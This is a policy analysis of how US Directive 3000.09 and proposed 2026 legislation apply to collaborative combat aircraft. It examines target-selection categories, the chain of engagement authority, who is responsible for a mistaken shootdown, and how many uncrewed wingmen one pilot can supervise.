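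### Five orders to a CCA

The Pentagon classifies weapon systems rather than individual orders, so the table assumes a separate version of the CCA for each row, built to accept only the order in that row.

| Order | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire at this track" | Semi-autonomous | None |
| "Engage this flight of four" | Semi-autonomous | None |
| "Engage any aircraft of this type in this area" | Autonomous | Both |
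| "Defend the crewed fighter against incoming missiles" | Autonomous | None, if the operator can stop an engagement in time |
| "Defend yourself" | Autonomous | None, if the operator can stop an engagement in time and the targets are materiel |

The rules are easiest to apply when the pilot fires at one track, because the pilot has selected an individual target. An AIM-120 could still find a different aircraft, since it searches with its own radar at the end of its flight. The Department of Defense nevertheless counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, as long as crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

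The flight of four is nearly as clear a case, because the directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets and gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as its first example. Once the pilot has selected the flight, the software can decide which jet to attack first and when to shoot.

The directive is harder to apply if the group breaks up. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Fighters scatter faster than tanks, and may well do so at the first sign of an attack. The directive doesn't specify when a scattered flight stops counting as the same group, so in practice the company that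 wrote the software for matching old tracks to new ones would decide.

An order to engage any aircraft of one type in an area falls outside the definition, because a general class of targets, or a specific type "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", is not a specific target group. Under such an order, the pilot approves a description and the software finds aircraft that fit it. The description may not distinguish enemy aircraft from friendly ones, since Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27.

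Making the area smaller or the time shorter doesn't change the category, and neither does giving the pilot a cancel button. A cancel button would make the aircraft operator-supervised, but the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons only cover defence. If exactly four enemy jets of that type were in the area, the order to engage the flight and the order to engage the type would lead to attacks on the same four aircraft, but only the order to engage the type would require a weapon that the Pentagon's leaders had reviewed. The orders differ because the order to engage the type would also let the aircraft attack a fifth jet of that type if one arrived.

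When the CCA defends the crewed fighter, nobody has time to pick each incoming missile, so the software selects the targets and the system is autonomous. It can still skip the senior reviews if it qualifies for the exemption for operator-supervised systems. A missile is plainly materiel, the attack is time-critical, and the exemption covers "networked" defence of a platform with people aboard, which should include defence by a wingman flying nearby. The supervision is doubtful, because a fast missile covers ten miles in under 20 seconds and the pilot is likely to spend those seconds trying to dodge it. If the pilot can't realistically stop a bad engagement, the aircraft isn't operator-supervised in the Pentagon's sense and the exemption doesn't apply.

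The CCA might also fire on the enemy fighter that launched the missile, to stop it from launching another. The exemption is for intercepting attacks, and those words fit a missile in flight much better than the aircraft that fired it, even though many pilots would call shooting at the fighter defence.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not have that limit, since its wording doesn't mention "local defense" or "time-critical or saturation attacks". On paper, a CCA therefore has more freedom to defend itself than to defend the pilot it accompanies. The Air Force expects to send some of these jets ahead of the crewed fighters, where they will be under threat most of the time. Permission to defend themselves could then come close to permission to attack anything hostile nearby.

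### Is a fighter with a pilot in it "materiel"?

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only materiel targets, and most of the enemy aircraft that threaten a CCA will have people in them. Whether the exemptions extend to engaging those aircraft depends on the meaning of "materiel". The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines it broadly as the items that equip and support military activities, a definition that includes a fighter but not its pilot.

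The 2012 version of the directive worded the limit differently, allowing supervised defensive systems to select targets but excluding humans as targets. This leaves the same gap, because a weapon can target a crewed aircraft and kill its pilot without selecting the pilot as a target.

The broader reading, in which a crewed fighter is materiel, probably fits the words better. It also fits existing military practice, since Aegis and Patriot can engage aircraft as well as missiles. However, the word was probably meant to stop machines from choosing to kill people unless the Pentagon's leaders have looked at the design, which counts against the broader reading. A ship's automatic defences shoot at things coming towards the ship, whereas a CCA can fly towards the enemy, be threatened there and respond. It is far from obvious that whoever wrote the exemption had that in mind.

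A program office under pressure to deliver aircraft has a strong incentive to choose the broader reading. The Pentagon could settle the question with one sentence stating whether a crewed vehicle counts as materiel.

### An aircraft that could choose its targets but isn't supposed to

A single CCA will accept many kinds of order, and its software may be able to do things that the Air Force has decided not to let it do. Just Security describes a similar case in a smaller drone, the Altius, made by Anduril, which also makes the FQ-44. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators in the field make the final decision on every target. The Altius could probably work as an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

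The directive handles such cases badly because it defines autonomous weapons by capability and semi-autonomous weapons by intended use, so the same jet can meet both definitions. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if the Pentagon intends it to engage only targets an operator has selected.

The rules for the senior reviews have the same problem. Paragraph 1.2.c requires approval for autonomous weapons, "including weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". Read by itself, this would cover a CCA that had an autonomous attack mode, even if the Air Force had locked that mode. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which the Pentagon intends it to act autonomously, so a weapon with a locked mode that nobody plans to use might be exempt. The flow chart that staff can use to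 work out whether they need a review is looser. It exempts any weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system" and doesn't mention modes.

Suppose the Air Force buys mission software that can attack targets by aircraft type, then disables that feature, which is included only because the company sells it to another customer. A lawyer could argue from paragraph 1.2.c that the aircraft needs both reviews, while a program manager could conclude from the flow chart that it needs neither. The lawyer has the better argument, because the Department of Defense says only that the chart "can help determine" whether a review is necessary. But a busy office is more likely to follow the chart than to compare paragraphs.

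The directive requires combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations around the world, to make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander who unlocked attack-by-type during a war would be breaking policy unless the deputy secretary had granted a waiver. How well this rule works depends on how hard the feature is to turn on. Removing the code is much safer than hiding a menu option, but the directive doesn't require either.

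Software updates raise the same issue more often. If an update lets a semi-autonomous CCA select its own targets, the aircraft becomes a new autonomous weapon and needs the senior reviews unless another exemption applies. An update to an autonomous CCA that the officials have already approved needs new approval if the aircraft's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures would "substantially differ" from what they approved. The directive does not define "substantially". The working group can advise on whether a system needs approval, but only when a service or another part of the Pentagon asks.

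The review before formal development may also be hard to time for software updates. Formal development starts at a set milestone in a weapon program, normally years before the weapon enters service. Companies hope to ship CCA mission software every few weeks, and such an update may have no clear point at which formal development begins. The review before fielding would still apply, but by then the code would exist and squadrons might be waiting for it.

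The senior officials would never review many important updates, because those updates wouldn't move the aircraft from one category to another. A new version might label a radar track hostile more quickly, or match lost tracks to old targets less cautiously. Either change could lead to attacks on the wrong aircraft. In a semi-autonomous CCA, the pilot would still select every target, so the Air Force could approve the update through its normal channels.

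ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so it wants certification before the government awards a contract. That would help with hardware and the basic design of the cockpit controls. But if an aircraft's software can change in flight, a certificate issued before the contract would soon be out of date.

### The order to rewrite the directive

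In early June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It instructed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Just Security reported that it also required the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September.

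No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the work without releasing it. Congress should hear about a new version either way. DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) described a provision in that year's defense bill, since enacted, that requires the Pentagon to notify and brief certain lawmakers whenever it changes the directive.

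Democrats in Congress worry that the administration wants to use the update to weaken safety rules and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The order came after the Pentagon used AI systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran, and the presidential memorandum as a whole focuses on speed. But the memorandum's stated aim, as quoted by Just Security, is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI, and an update could just as well make the rules clearer. The Just Security essay recommends a tighter definition of "specific target group" and guidance on AI that plans attacks but is not part of a weapon.

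The Pentagon could loosen the rules with a minor-looking edit that let a type of aircraft within a set area count as a specific target group. An order to attack by type would then be classed as semi-autonomous and would no longer need either senior review. That would matter more for CCAs than almost any other edit, even if the phrase about human judgment stayed, because that phrase constrains little by itself.

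### What Congress may put into law

Congress is considering whether to turn parts of the directive into law, which a later administration couldn't rewrite alone. It would do so through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. A February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, gave lawmakers a reason to act.

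The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would write the existing reviews into law, keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and define part of what it means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of which targets it selected and why. In the same text, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

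For CCAs, the record-keeping could be the most valuable part. After a bad shot, investigators would want to know what the software proposed, what it showed the pilot and which track it was targeting. The directive already requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but a legal duty to keep records of target selection would be much harder to skip.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a proposed ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban is weaker than the headline suggests because it relies on the same flexible phrase as the directive. An order to attack aircraft of a given type could remain legal if the Pentagon judged the level of human involvement to be appropriate.

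The committee also wants an incident repository, a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a pilot notices a CCA lining up on the wrong aircraft and cancels the attack, there is no accident to investigate, but every other squadron with the same software would want to know. Commercial aviation has long learned from such near misses. The House committee proposed a similar system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, an idea that Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called "disruptive", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The House committee would also extend the directive to AI that helps plan missions, according to the same magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

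Much of the Senate text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished, though the committee's wording may differ in places. The bill would turn the directive's policy into law, with some stricter terms. Reviews would come before prototyping, each approval would last three years, and the Pentagon would have to review AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are not on the bill's list of exceptions, so a CCA's mission software might need a review even if a pilot selected every target.

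The bill is looser in other ways. The under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology official, would conduct both reviews, consulting the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose a vote, which would leave the research and engineering office as the main check on new technology. The bill also drops the words "local defense" from the exception for supervised defensive weapons, which would make it easier for a CCA to protect a fighter from farther away under the exception. An exempt weapon would not be subject to the reviews or to the bill's general duties on human judgment and monitoring, but the ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still cover it.

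One exception would allow weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary of defense would have to review such a weapon, find it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and notify the congressional defense committees. Any of those committees would then have 30 days to object. This procedure is more open than the directive's waiver, which does not involve Congress.

Testing is another weak point. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure these systems work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

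People who know the directive disagree about how much of it belongs in law. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he understood the military's wish to be left alone, but that the country shouldn't "just rely on an individual policy in the Pentagon". Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 version, preferred a general legal framework that lets the Pentagon adapt as the technology changes. The uncertainty over the rewrite strengthens Shanahan's case, because the administration could change the main American rule on autonomous weapons with little public debate. Details such as the meaning of "specific target group" are probably better left to policy, provided the Pentagon publishes them.

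The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. By December 4, leaders of the two chambers were close to releasing a final package, perhaps within days, according to Bloomberg coverage cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was not yet clear whether the package would include the sections on autonomous weapons or the incident repository.

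## Who holds the authority to engage, and who answers for a mistake?

Directive 3000.09 governs which weapons the Pentagon may build and field. Other orders determine who may fire them on a given day. These orders start with the president and the secretary of defense and reach the pilot through several layers of command. Each commander can withhold some of the authority they receive, attach conditions to it or pass it on, but can't pass on more than they received.

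### From the president to the flight lead

The U.S. Air Force's 2019 counterair doctrine describes rules of engagement as a way to convey how national leaders and senior commanders intend force to be used. The rules might, for instance, forbid pilots to shoot across a border or at aircraft they can't see with their own eyes.

A joint force commander runs the campaign on land, at sea and in the air, and usually puts an air component commander in charge of the air fighting. That officer normally runs air defence and airspace control too. Controlling agencies handle the fight minute by minute from ground radar posts and from aircraft such as the E-7A. Below them is the flight lead, the pilot in charge of a small formation.

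Before a fighter shoots, these people may have to give three permissions. Identification authority is the power to label a track friendly or hostile, commit authority is the power to send a fighter into position for an attack, and engagement authority is the power to approve the attack. The officer in charge of air defence can delegate all three to regional or sector commanders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases*, a doctrine advisory.

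| Level | What it decides | What it may pass down |
|---|---|---|
| President and secretary of defense | Whether to use force, against whom, and the basic rules of engagement | Authority to engage within those rules |
| Joint force commander | Aims of the campaign, further limits, and how much risk of misidentification to accept | Identification, commit and engagement authority |
| Air component commander | The air defence plan, the criteria for identification, and the daily missions | All three, with limits on area, time or type of target |
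| Controlling agency | Which fighters go after which tracks, and often whether they may shoot | Permission for one shot, or for a flight to judge for itself |
| Flight lead | Which aircraft in the flight attacks which target | Tasks for wingmen, but no wider permission to fire |

A controller with commit authority but no engagement authority can send a fighter towards an intruder, but someone more senior has to approve the shot. CCA software would need separate orders for positioning and attacking to preserve that distinction.

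Commanders keep engagement authority at senior levels when a wrong shot could widen a war, and delegate it when there is no time to ask. In ground-based air defence, for example, small missile units may fire at cruise missiles and drones on their own authority, while decisions about crewed enemy aircraft normally stay at sector level or above.

The Air Force generally wants its pilots to fight without asking permission at every step. Its doctrine quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on the first six months of the war in Afghanistan, when new links let distant headquarters follow the fighting closely. Senior leaders often intervened in small decisions because they could, and some moving targets got away. The Air Force prefers the example of its patrols over southern Iraq, where pilots faced many restrictions on attacking air defences but had wide freedom in how they flew each mission.

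CCAs will make it more tempting for senior commanders to interfere. A general can't fly an F-22 from headquarters, but the command link to a CCA could in principle run to any suitable console.

### How a pilot decides that an aircraft is hostile

US pilots can fire at an aircraft if it commits a hostile act, shows hostile intent, or belongs to a force that has been declared hostile. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States or its forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which a pilot might infer from a fighter that turns toward them, locks on its radar and ignores warnings. In a full war, commanders can declare the enemy's forces hostile. Pilots can then fire without waiting for an act or a threat, once they establish that an aircraft belongs to those forces. In the kind of war for which the Air Force is buying CCAs, the decision to fire would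 therefore depend mostly on identification.

The Air Force divides combat identification into three levels. Crews establish whether an aircraft is friend, foe or neutral, then what type it is, and then, if they can, what it intends to do. Software is well suited to matching a radar return with a type of aircraft. Intent is much harder to identify, because a turn towards a tanker could be the start of an attack or an airliner's detour around a storm.

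US commanders always keep the right and duty to defend their units, so self-defence bypasses much of the chain of permission. It is less clear how far a pilot should go to save an uncrewed jet. In 2019, President Trump called off strikes on Iran after it shot down an American surveillance drone, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-machine teaming* (2018), a concept note on robotics and AI, describes an American underwater drone that the Chinese navy pulled from the sea and returned five days later. The ministry thought unclear law had probably led China to treat the drone differently from a crewed warship. A commander might well write stricter rules for defending a CCA than for defending an F-22, even though Directive 3000.09 tends towards the opposite approach.

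Crews can positively identify an aircraft from coded replies, its radar signature, a sighting or a record of where it took off. Without such evidence, they can treat an aircraft as hostile if it breaks the rules on height, route or timing that friendly aircraft follow. They can also label a whole formation based on one identified member (guilt by association). Programmers can automate these methods fairly easily, and Aegis ships and Patriot batteries already have automatic identification modes. These save time in a crowded fight, but they can mislabel friends and civilians, or protect an enemy by labelling it friendly.

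Commanders set a weapons control status to adjust how much proof a shooter needs before firing. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight", the usual setting, lets them fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly, as long as the rules of engagement allow it.

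Switching the weapons control status from tight to free would make every unknown track a permitted target for a CCA, even though its sensors and software could be working as before. US forces have generally announced the status by voice or text chat instead of over the datalinks that carry tracks. A pilot hears the change, but a CCA doesn't receive it until someone enters it. If the operator forgets to enter a change back to tight, the CCA will continue to treat unknown tracks as permitted targets.

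### When the controls change hands

A fighter pilot normally stays with one aircraft and formation for a whole mission, but a CCA can change operators in flight. The US services want to be able to pass control of their CCAs to one another. They have agreed on a common baseline for command and control, communications and autonomy, according to Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

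Glenn Ferguson, who directs Boeing's MQ-28 program, said that American and Australian fighter pilots will be technically able to take turns flying the same jet (Trimble, 2026, *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*). But a shared interface only determines which messages the aircraft will accept. The two governments still have to agree whose rules of engagement apply when an American pilot flies an Australian jet, and coalition members often refuse to take part in certain kinds of attack.

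In *Human-machine teaming*, the British ministry argues that control should go to whoever has the best picture of the situation. It proposes a pool of uncrewed systems that many operators can borrow from, with an owner who tracks the loans and preset limits on what each borrower may do. Someone in an operations room might get permission to aim a drone's camera briefly, but not to fly the aircraft. The same limits would suit weapons, because an operator could then steer a CCA or use its radar without being able to give release consent.

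CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* imagines a squadron of F-35s and their CCAs sweeping the sky for enemy fighters. The command post learns that enemy stealth fighters are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away and sends the CCAs to help. The F-35s continue at greater risk than planned. CSIS would give the cockpit control in missions that need quick adjustments, and the command centre control in missions that need many aircraft to concentrate on one objective. Its own example changes from one kind of mission to the other within minutes.

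Suppose the F-35 flight lead had approved a shot just before handing over the CCAs. That approval should lapse by default at the handover, because otherwise the new operator would be answerable for an attack they never considered. The CCA may miss its chance to fire, but someone currently in charge will have approved every launch. Engineers could add a rule that only the current operator may start an attack, while the previous operator and the controlling agency may still stop one. The Australian missile test did not raise this problem because the E-7A operator who had custody of the MQ-28 also authorized the shot.

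### Whose choices settle the outcome?

The person who must approve an engagement holds formal authority over it. Effective authority belongs to the people whose choices largely determine what that person will approve, and many of them work far from the fighting.

Specialists write the threat library, the file of stored signatures that an aircraft compares with what it detects. For the F-35, American specialists do much of this work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. If the library has no entry for a neutral country's patrol aircraft, the software may match it to the nearest enemy type or label it unknown. Either result could make the patrol aircraft a target under "weapons free".

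Others choose the confidence threshold, the score at which software changes a track from "unknown" to "hostile". Suppose a cautious setting labels 70 percent of enemy aircraft hostile, along with 1 percent of all other aircraft. An eager setting catches 90 percent of the enemy but also mislabels 5 percent of the others. These figures are invented, but any classifier involves some trade of this kind. The share of "hostile" labels that are wrong also depends on who is in the sky:

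| Setting | 20 enemy aircraft, 80 others | 5 enemy aircraft, 95 others |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | About 5% of hostile labels are wrong | About 21% |
| Eager | About 18% | About 51% |

In the bottom right corner, the software labels an average of 4.5 enemy aircraft and 4.75 other aircraft as hostile, so a pilot who approved every suggestion would shoot at the wrong aircraft slightly more than half the time. The symbol on the screen could look the same in all four cases. The people who picked the setting and sent the aircraft into that airspace would have done more to determine the number of mistaken shots than the pilot who approved them.

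Commanders sometimes accept weaker identification, such as when letting one bomber through would be worse than a mistaken shot. In a crewed force, pilots receive this decision in words and interpret it. For a CCA, somebody has to turn "accept more risk" into a number. If a software engineer picks that number, they make part of the commander's decision.

Mission planners and screen designers also have a share in the decision to fire. CSIS notes that the daily air tasking process, which turns a commander's aims into missions, will determine what CCAs carry. Planners will presumably also set the patrol areas and some of the conditions for firing. Designers decide whether the pilot sees "hostile" or "82 percent match", whether the second most likely identity appears at all, and which target the software highlights first.

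The British ministry warned in 2018 that AI could filter information until only one rational choice remained, creating "the illusion of a human made decision". DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* makes a related argument that effective teaming with CCAs depends on people owning and understanding the data the aircraft use to carry out tactical decisions. A pilot can hardly audit a threat library before take-off, but commanders could reasonably expect the officers who approve the library and the thresholds to own and understand that data.

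Formal authority still has some value, because a pilot who has just heard a distress call on the radio can refuse a shot even when every stored signature supports it.

### Teammate or tool?

Military doctrine describes collaborative combat aircraft both as teammates and as tools, and the two descriptions imply different things about authority. A teammate can receive an order, use judgement and share the blame, but whoever uses a tool remains responsible for the result because the tool can't do any of these things.

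The British concept note contains both ideas. It calls for people to "train and grow with our AI assistants", and its glossary describes an autonomous system as able to understand higher-level intent. But it also treats uncrewed systems as assets that can be lent out, and an annex explains that no machine has legal or ethical autonomy, now or in the foreseeable future, because each one works only after a human has given it a task. Risk "will remain a human responsibility". In a later paper for the same ministry, *Decision-making*, Walker and Smeddle (2024) ask how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions. This wording treats the team as the decision-maker and leaves open who in the team decides.

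The US Air Force issued a doctrine note on AI in April 2025. Air University's video summary, *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists "guiding collaborative combat aircraft" among the uses of AI and says that human-machine teaming "isn't just a tool". That phrase describes the practice of teaming and doesn't give the aircraft a higher status. The summary also lists biased data and cyberattacks among the risks.

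CSIS goes further and wants to build mission command into the algorithms. Mission command is the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and trusting them to work out how. A human subordinate given such an order also has duties, such as refusing a plainly illegal order, and can stand trial for breaking them, but a CCA would have the same freedom to work out how to act without those duties.

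Governments that write about accountability consistently treat the weapon as a tool and people as responsible for its use. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians fall on people, not weapons. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for clear human responsibility. Australia, in a 2019 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, described a "system of control" that begins with design and testing and continues through training, rules of engagement and review after the action.

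British policy has moved towards accepting human control that is exercised in advance. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence repeated that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits set beforehand. In the second case, the officer who sets a CCA's parameters could be the responsible human, which would formally recognise authority that such officers will have anyway.

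The choice of word may also affect how much a pilot trusts a CCA's label. When a trained wingman calls a contact hostile, the flight lead knows that a person has weighed the evidence and will have to defend the call later. A pilot who trusts a CCA's label as much is relying on a judgement that no person has made about that contact.

### One mistaken shot

Suppose a CCA is flying 40 miles ahead of an F-22 and picks up an aircraft that doesn't answer the coded query. Its software matches the radar return to an enemy military transport and labels the track hostile. The F-22 pilot, busy avoiding another fighter, looks at the label and approves a shot within five seconds. The target is an airliner with a broken transponder, and 90 people die.

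Lawyers would have reviewed the weapon long before the shot. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia have joined the treaty. The United States hasn't, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. The reviewers would have had little reason to reject a jet that fires a common missile on a pilot's order. They could have asked how often the software confuses airliners with military transports, but a new threat library might have changed that rate a week later. A legal review covers a weapon's expected uses, so it can't be used to excuse or condemn this particular shot.

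The pilot's legal liability depends on what was reasonable at the time. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. This pilot honestly believed the target was military, but a US court-martial can also punish negligence. Prosecutors would have to show that a careful pilot with the same screen, and the same fighter in pursuit, would have checked further. That would be hard if the Air Force had trained its pilots to rely on the label.

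Command responsibility fits the case poorly. The doctrine holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The CCA can't commit a crime and the pilot probably hasn't committed one, so the doctrine may not apply. But commanders also answer for their own decisions. A commander who had read reports of mislabelled airliners and still sent the aircraft into a civilian air route with weapons free could face charges for that decision.

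In the airliner example, investigators can at least start from one approved track. The law is less certain when nobody approved the individual target. In the example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how a commander who approved the original group as a target would be responsible for unlawful attacks on single tanks.

States are easier to hold responsible, in principle, because international law doesn't require a guilty individual. A government is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it can't avoid this by blaming software that its officers chose to use. If the CCA had been an Australian jet under an American pilot, the main claim would probably be against the United States. Australia could also face a claim if it had knowingly helped with an unlawful attack. But a reasonable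 mistake may not break the law of war, and then even the state may owe nothing.

A real precedent is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook for an attacking fighter and shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. No member of the crew stood trial. Relatives sued the United States and several makers of the ship's weapon system, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) an American appeals court dismissed the case, largely because US law bars claims that arise from combat. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The families of the 90 passengers might well also receive money from the state years later, with no finding against any person or company.

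### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow started from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that no one could fairly answer for a crime by a highly autonomous weapon. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. Its commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Other writers call the problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn.

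Sparrow's argument doesn't directly cover the airliner, because a pilot selected the target. But there is a smaller gap in responsibility one step earlier, in identifying the target. The pilot approved an attack on an enemy transport, but nobody decided that the airliner was one. That label came from a library, a threshold and a radar return that no person had ever considered together.

The usual reply is that people answer for the risks they choose to run. An artillery commander can't predict where every shell will land, but has to decide whether the likely spread is acceptable near a village. Someone likewise decided that the CCA's error rate was acceptable near an air route. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argued that developers and commanders should share responsibility, since all of them shape what the weapon does. This seems ethically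 right in the airliner case, but it is difficult in practice because a court is unlikely to convict any of twelve people who each made a small, defensible choice.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody acted with criminal intent. Under such a rule, the families would have a claim instead of having to hope for a voluntary payment. The Pentagon would also have a financial reason to care about false labels. But states would have to agree to the rule, and those with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from it.

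The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about blame landing on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even though the operator had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a surprised crew to fly the aircraft by hand.

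The F-22 pilot is in almost exactly this position. The approval is the most visible human act in the sequence, with a name and a time attached, while the choice of threshold might be a line in a settings file. The Air Force promises that a human will decide on every release, which is meant to keep people in control but also means there will always be a pilot to blame. Refusing could be risky for the pilot too. The British ministry suggested in 2018 that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of war better than people do. If CCAs came to be seen that way, a pilot who overrode a correct label and lost a tanker would have to justify the decision.

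Military history only partly supports Elish. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The only person court-martialled was an officer aboard the radar aircraft controlling the area, and he was acquitted. In 2002, an F-16 pilot over Afghanistan mistook a Canadian training exercise for hostile fire. A controller told him to hold fire, but he declared self-defence and dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers. The Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. Unlike him, the imaginary F-22 pilot followed the procedure, so the Black Hawk case is probably the better guide. The F-22 pilot might avoid conviction but still lose their career.

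The Air Force could reduce both problems by making the earlier choices as visible as the pilot's. A named officer could sign for each threat library and confidence threshold, as commanders already do for rules of engagement, and state the rate of false labels they would accept in that airspace. In the airliner case, investigators could then examine what that officer signed as well as the pilot's five-second decision.

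## How well can a pilot supervise several uncrewed wingmen?

In the airliner example, the F-22 pilot spent only five seconds on a label because another fighter was close behind. That pilot was supervising one CCA, but the Air Force wants each pilot to command several, which may all find targets at the same moment.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after its operator looks away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to work out what the machine is doing and give it a new instruction. While one machine runs by itself, the operator can deal with others, so:

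fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra one is the machine that the operator is dealing with at that moment.

The formula applies to an operator with no other tasks, but a fighter pilot also has to fly and survive. If only half of a pilot's attention is free for CCAs, the number the pilot can supervise falls by half. This table uses invented figures to show how much that number can change during one mission.

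| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Attention free for CCAs | CCAs the pilot can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 16 | One half | 8 |
| Closing on possible enemies | 1 minute | 15 seconds | 5 | Two fifths | 2 |
| Fight | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 | One third | 1 |

A pilot who is comfortable supervising eight CCAs on patrol will still have all eight when combat begins, even if they can then supervise only one. The bottom row therefore gives the number that matters for release consent.

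Even that number may be too high, because the formula works best when machines need attention one after another. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), a French simulator study, found that trained aircrew took about six seconds to check one target proposal from a drone. If four CCAs sent proposals together, the pilot would need about 24 seconds to check them all, and in that time two jets flying towards each other, each at ten miles a minute, would get eight miles closer.

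Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction time grows with the number of machines, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. At some point, adding another machine doesn't improve the result. Fan-out also falls when operators distrust a machine and step in before they need to.

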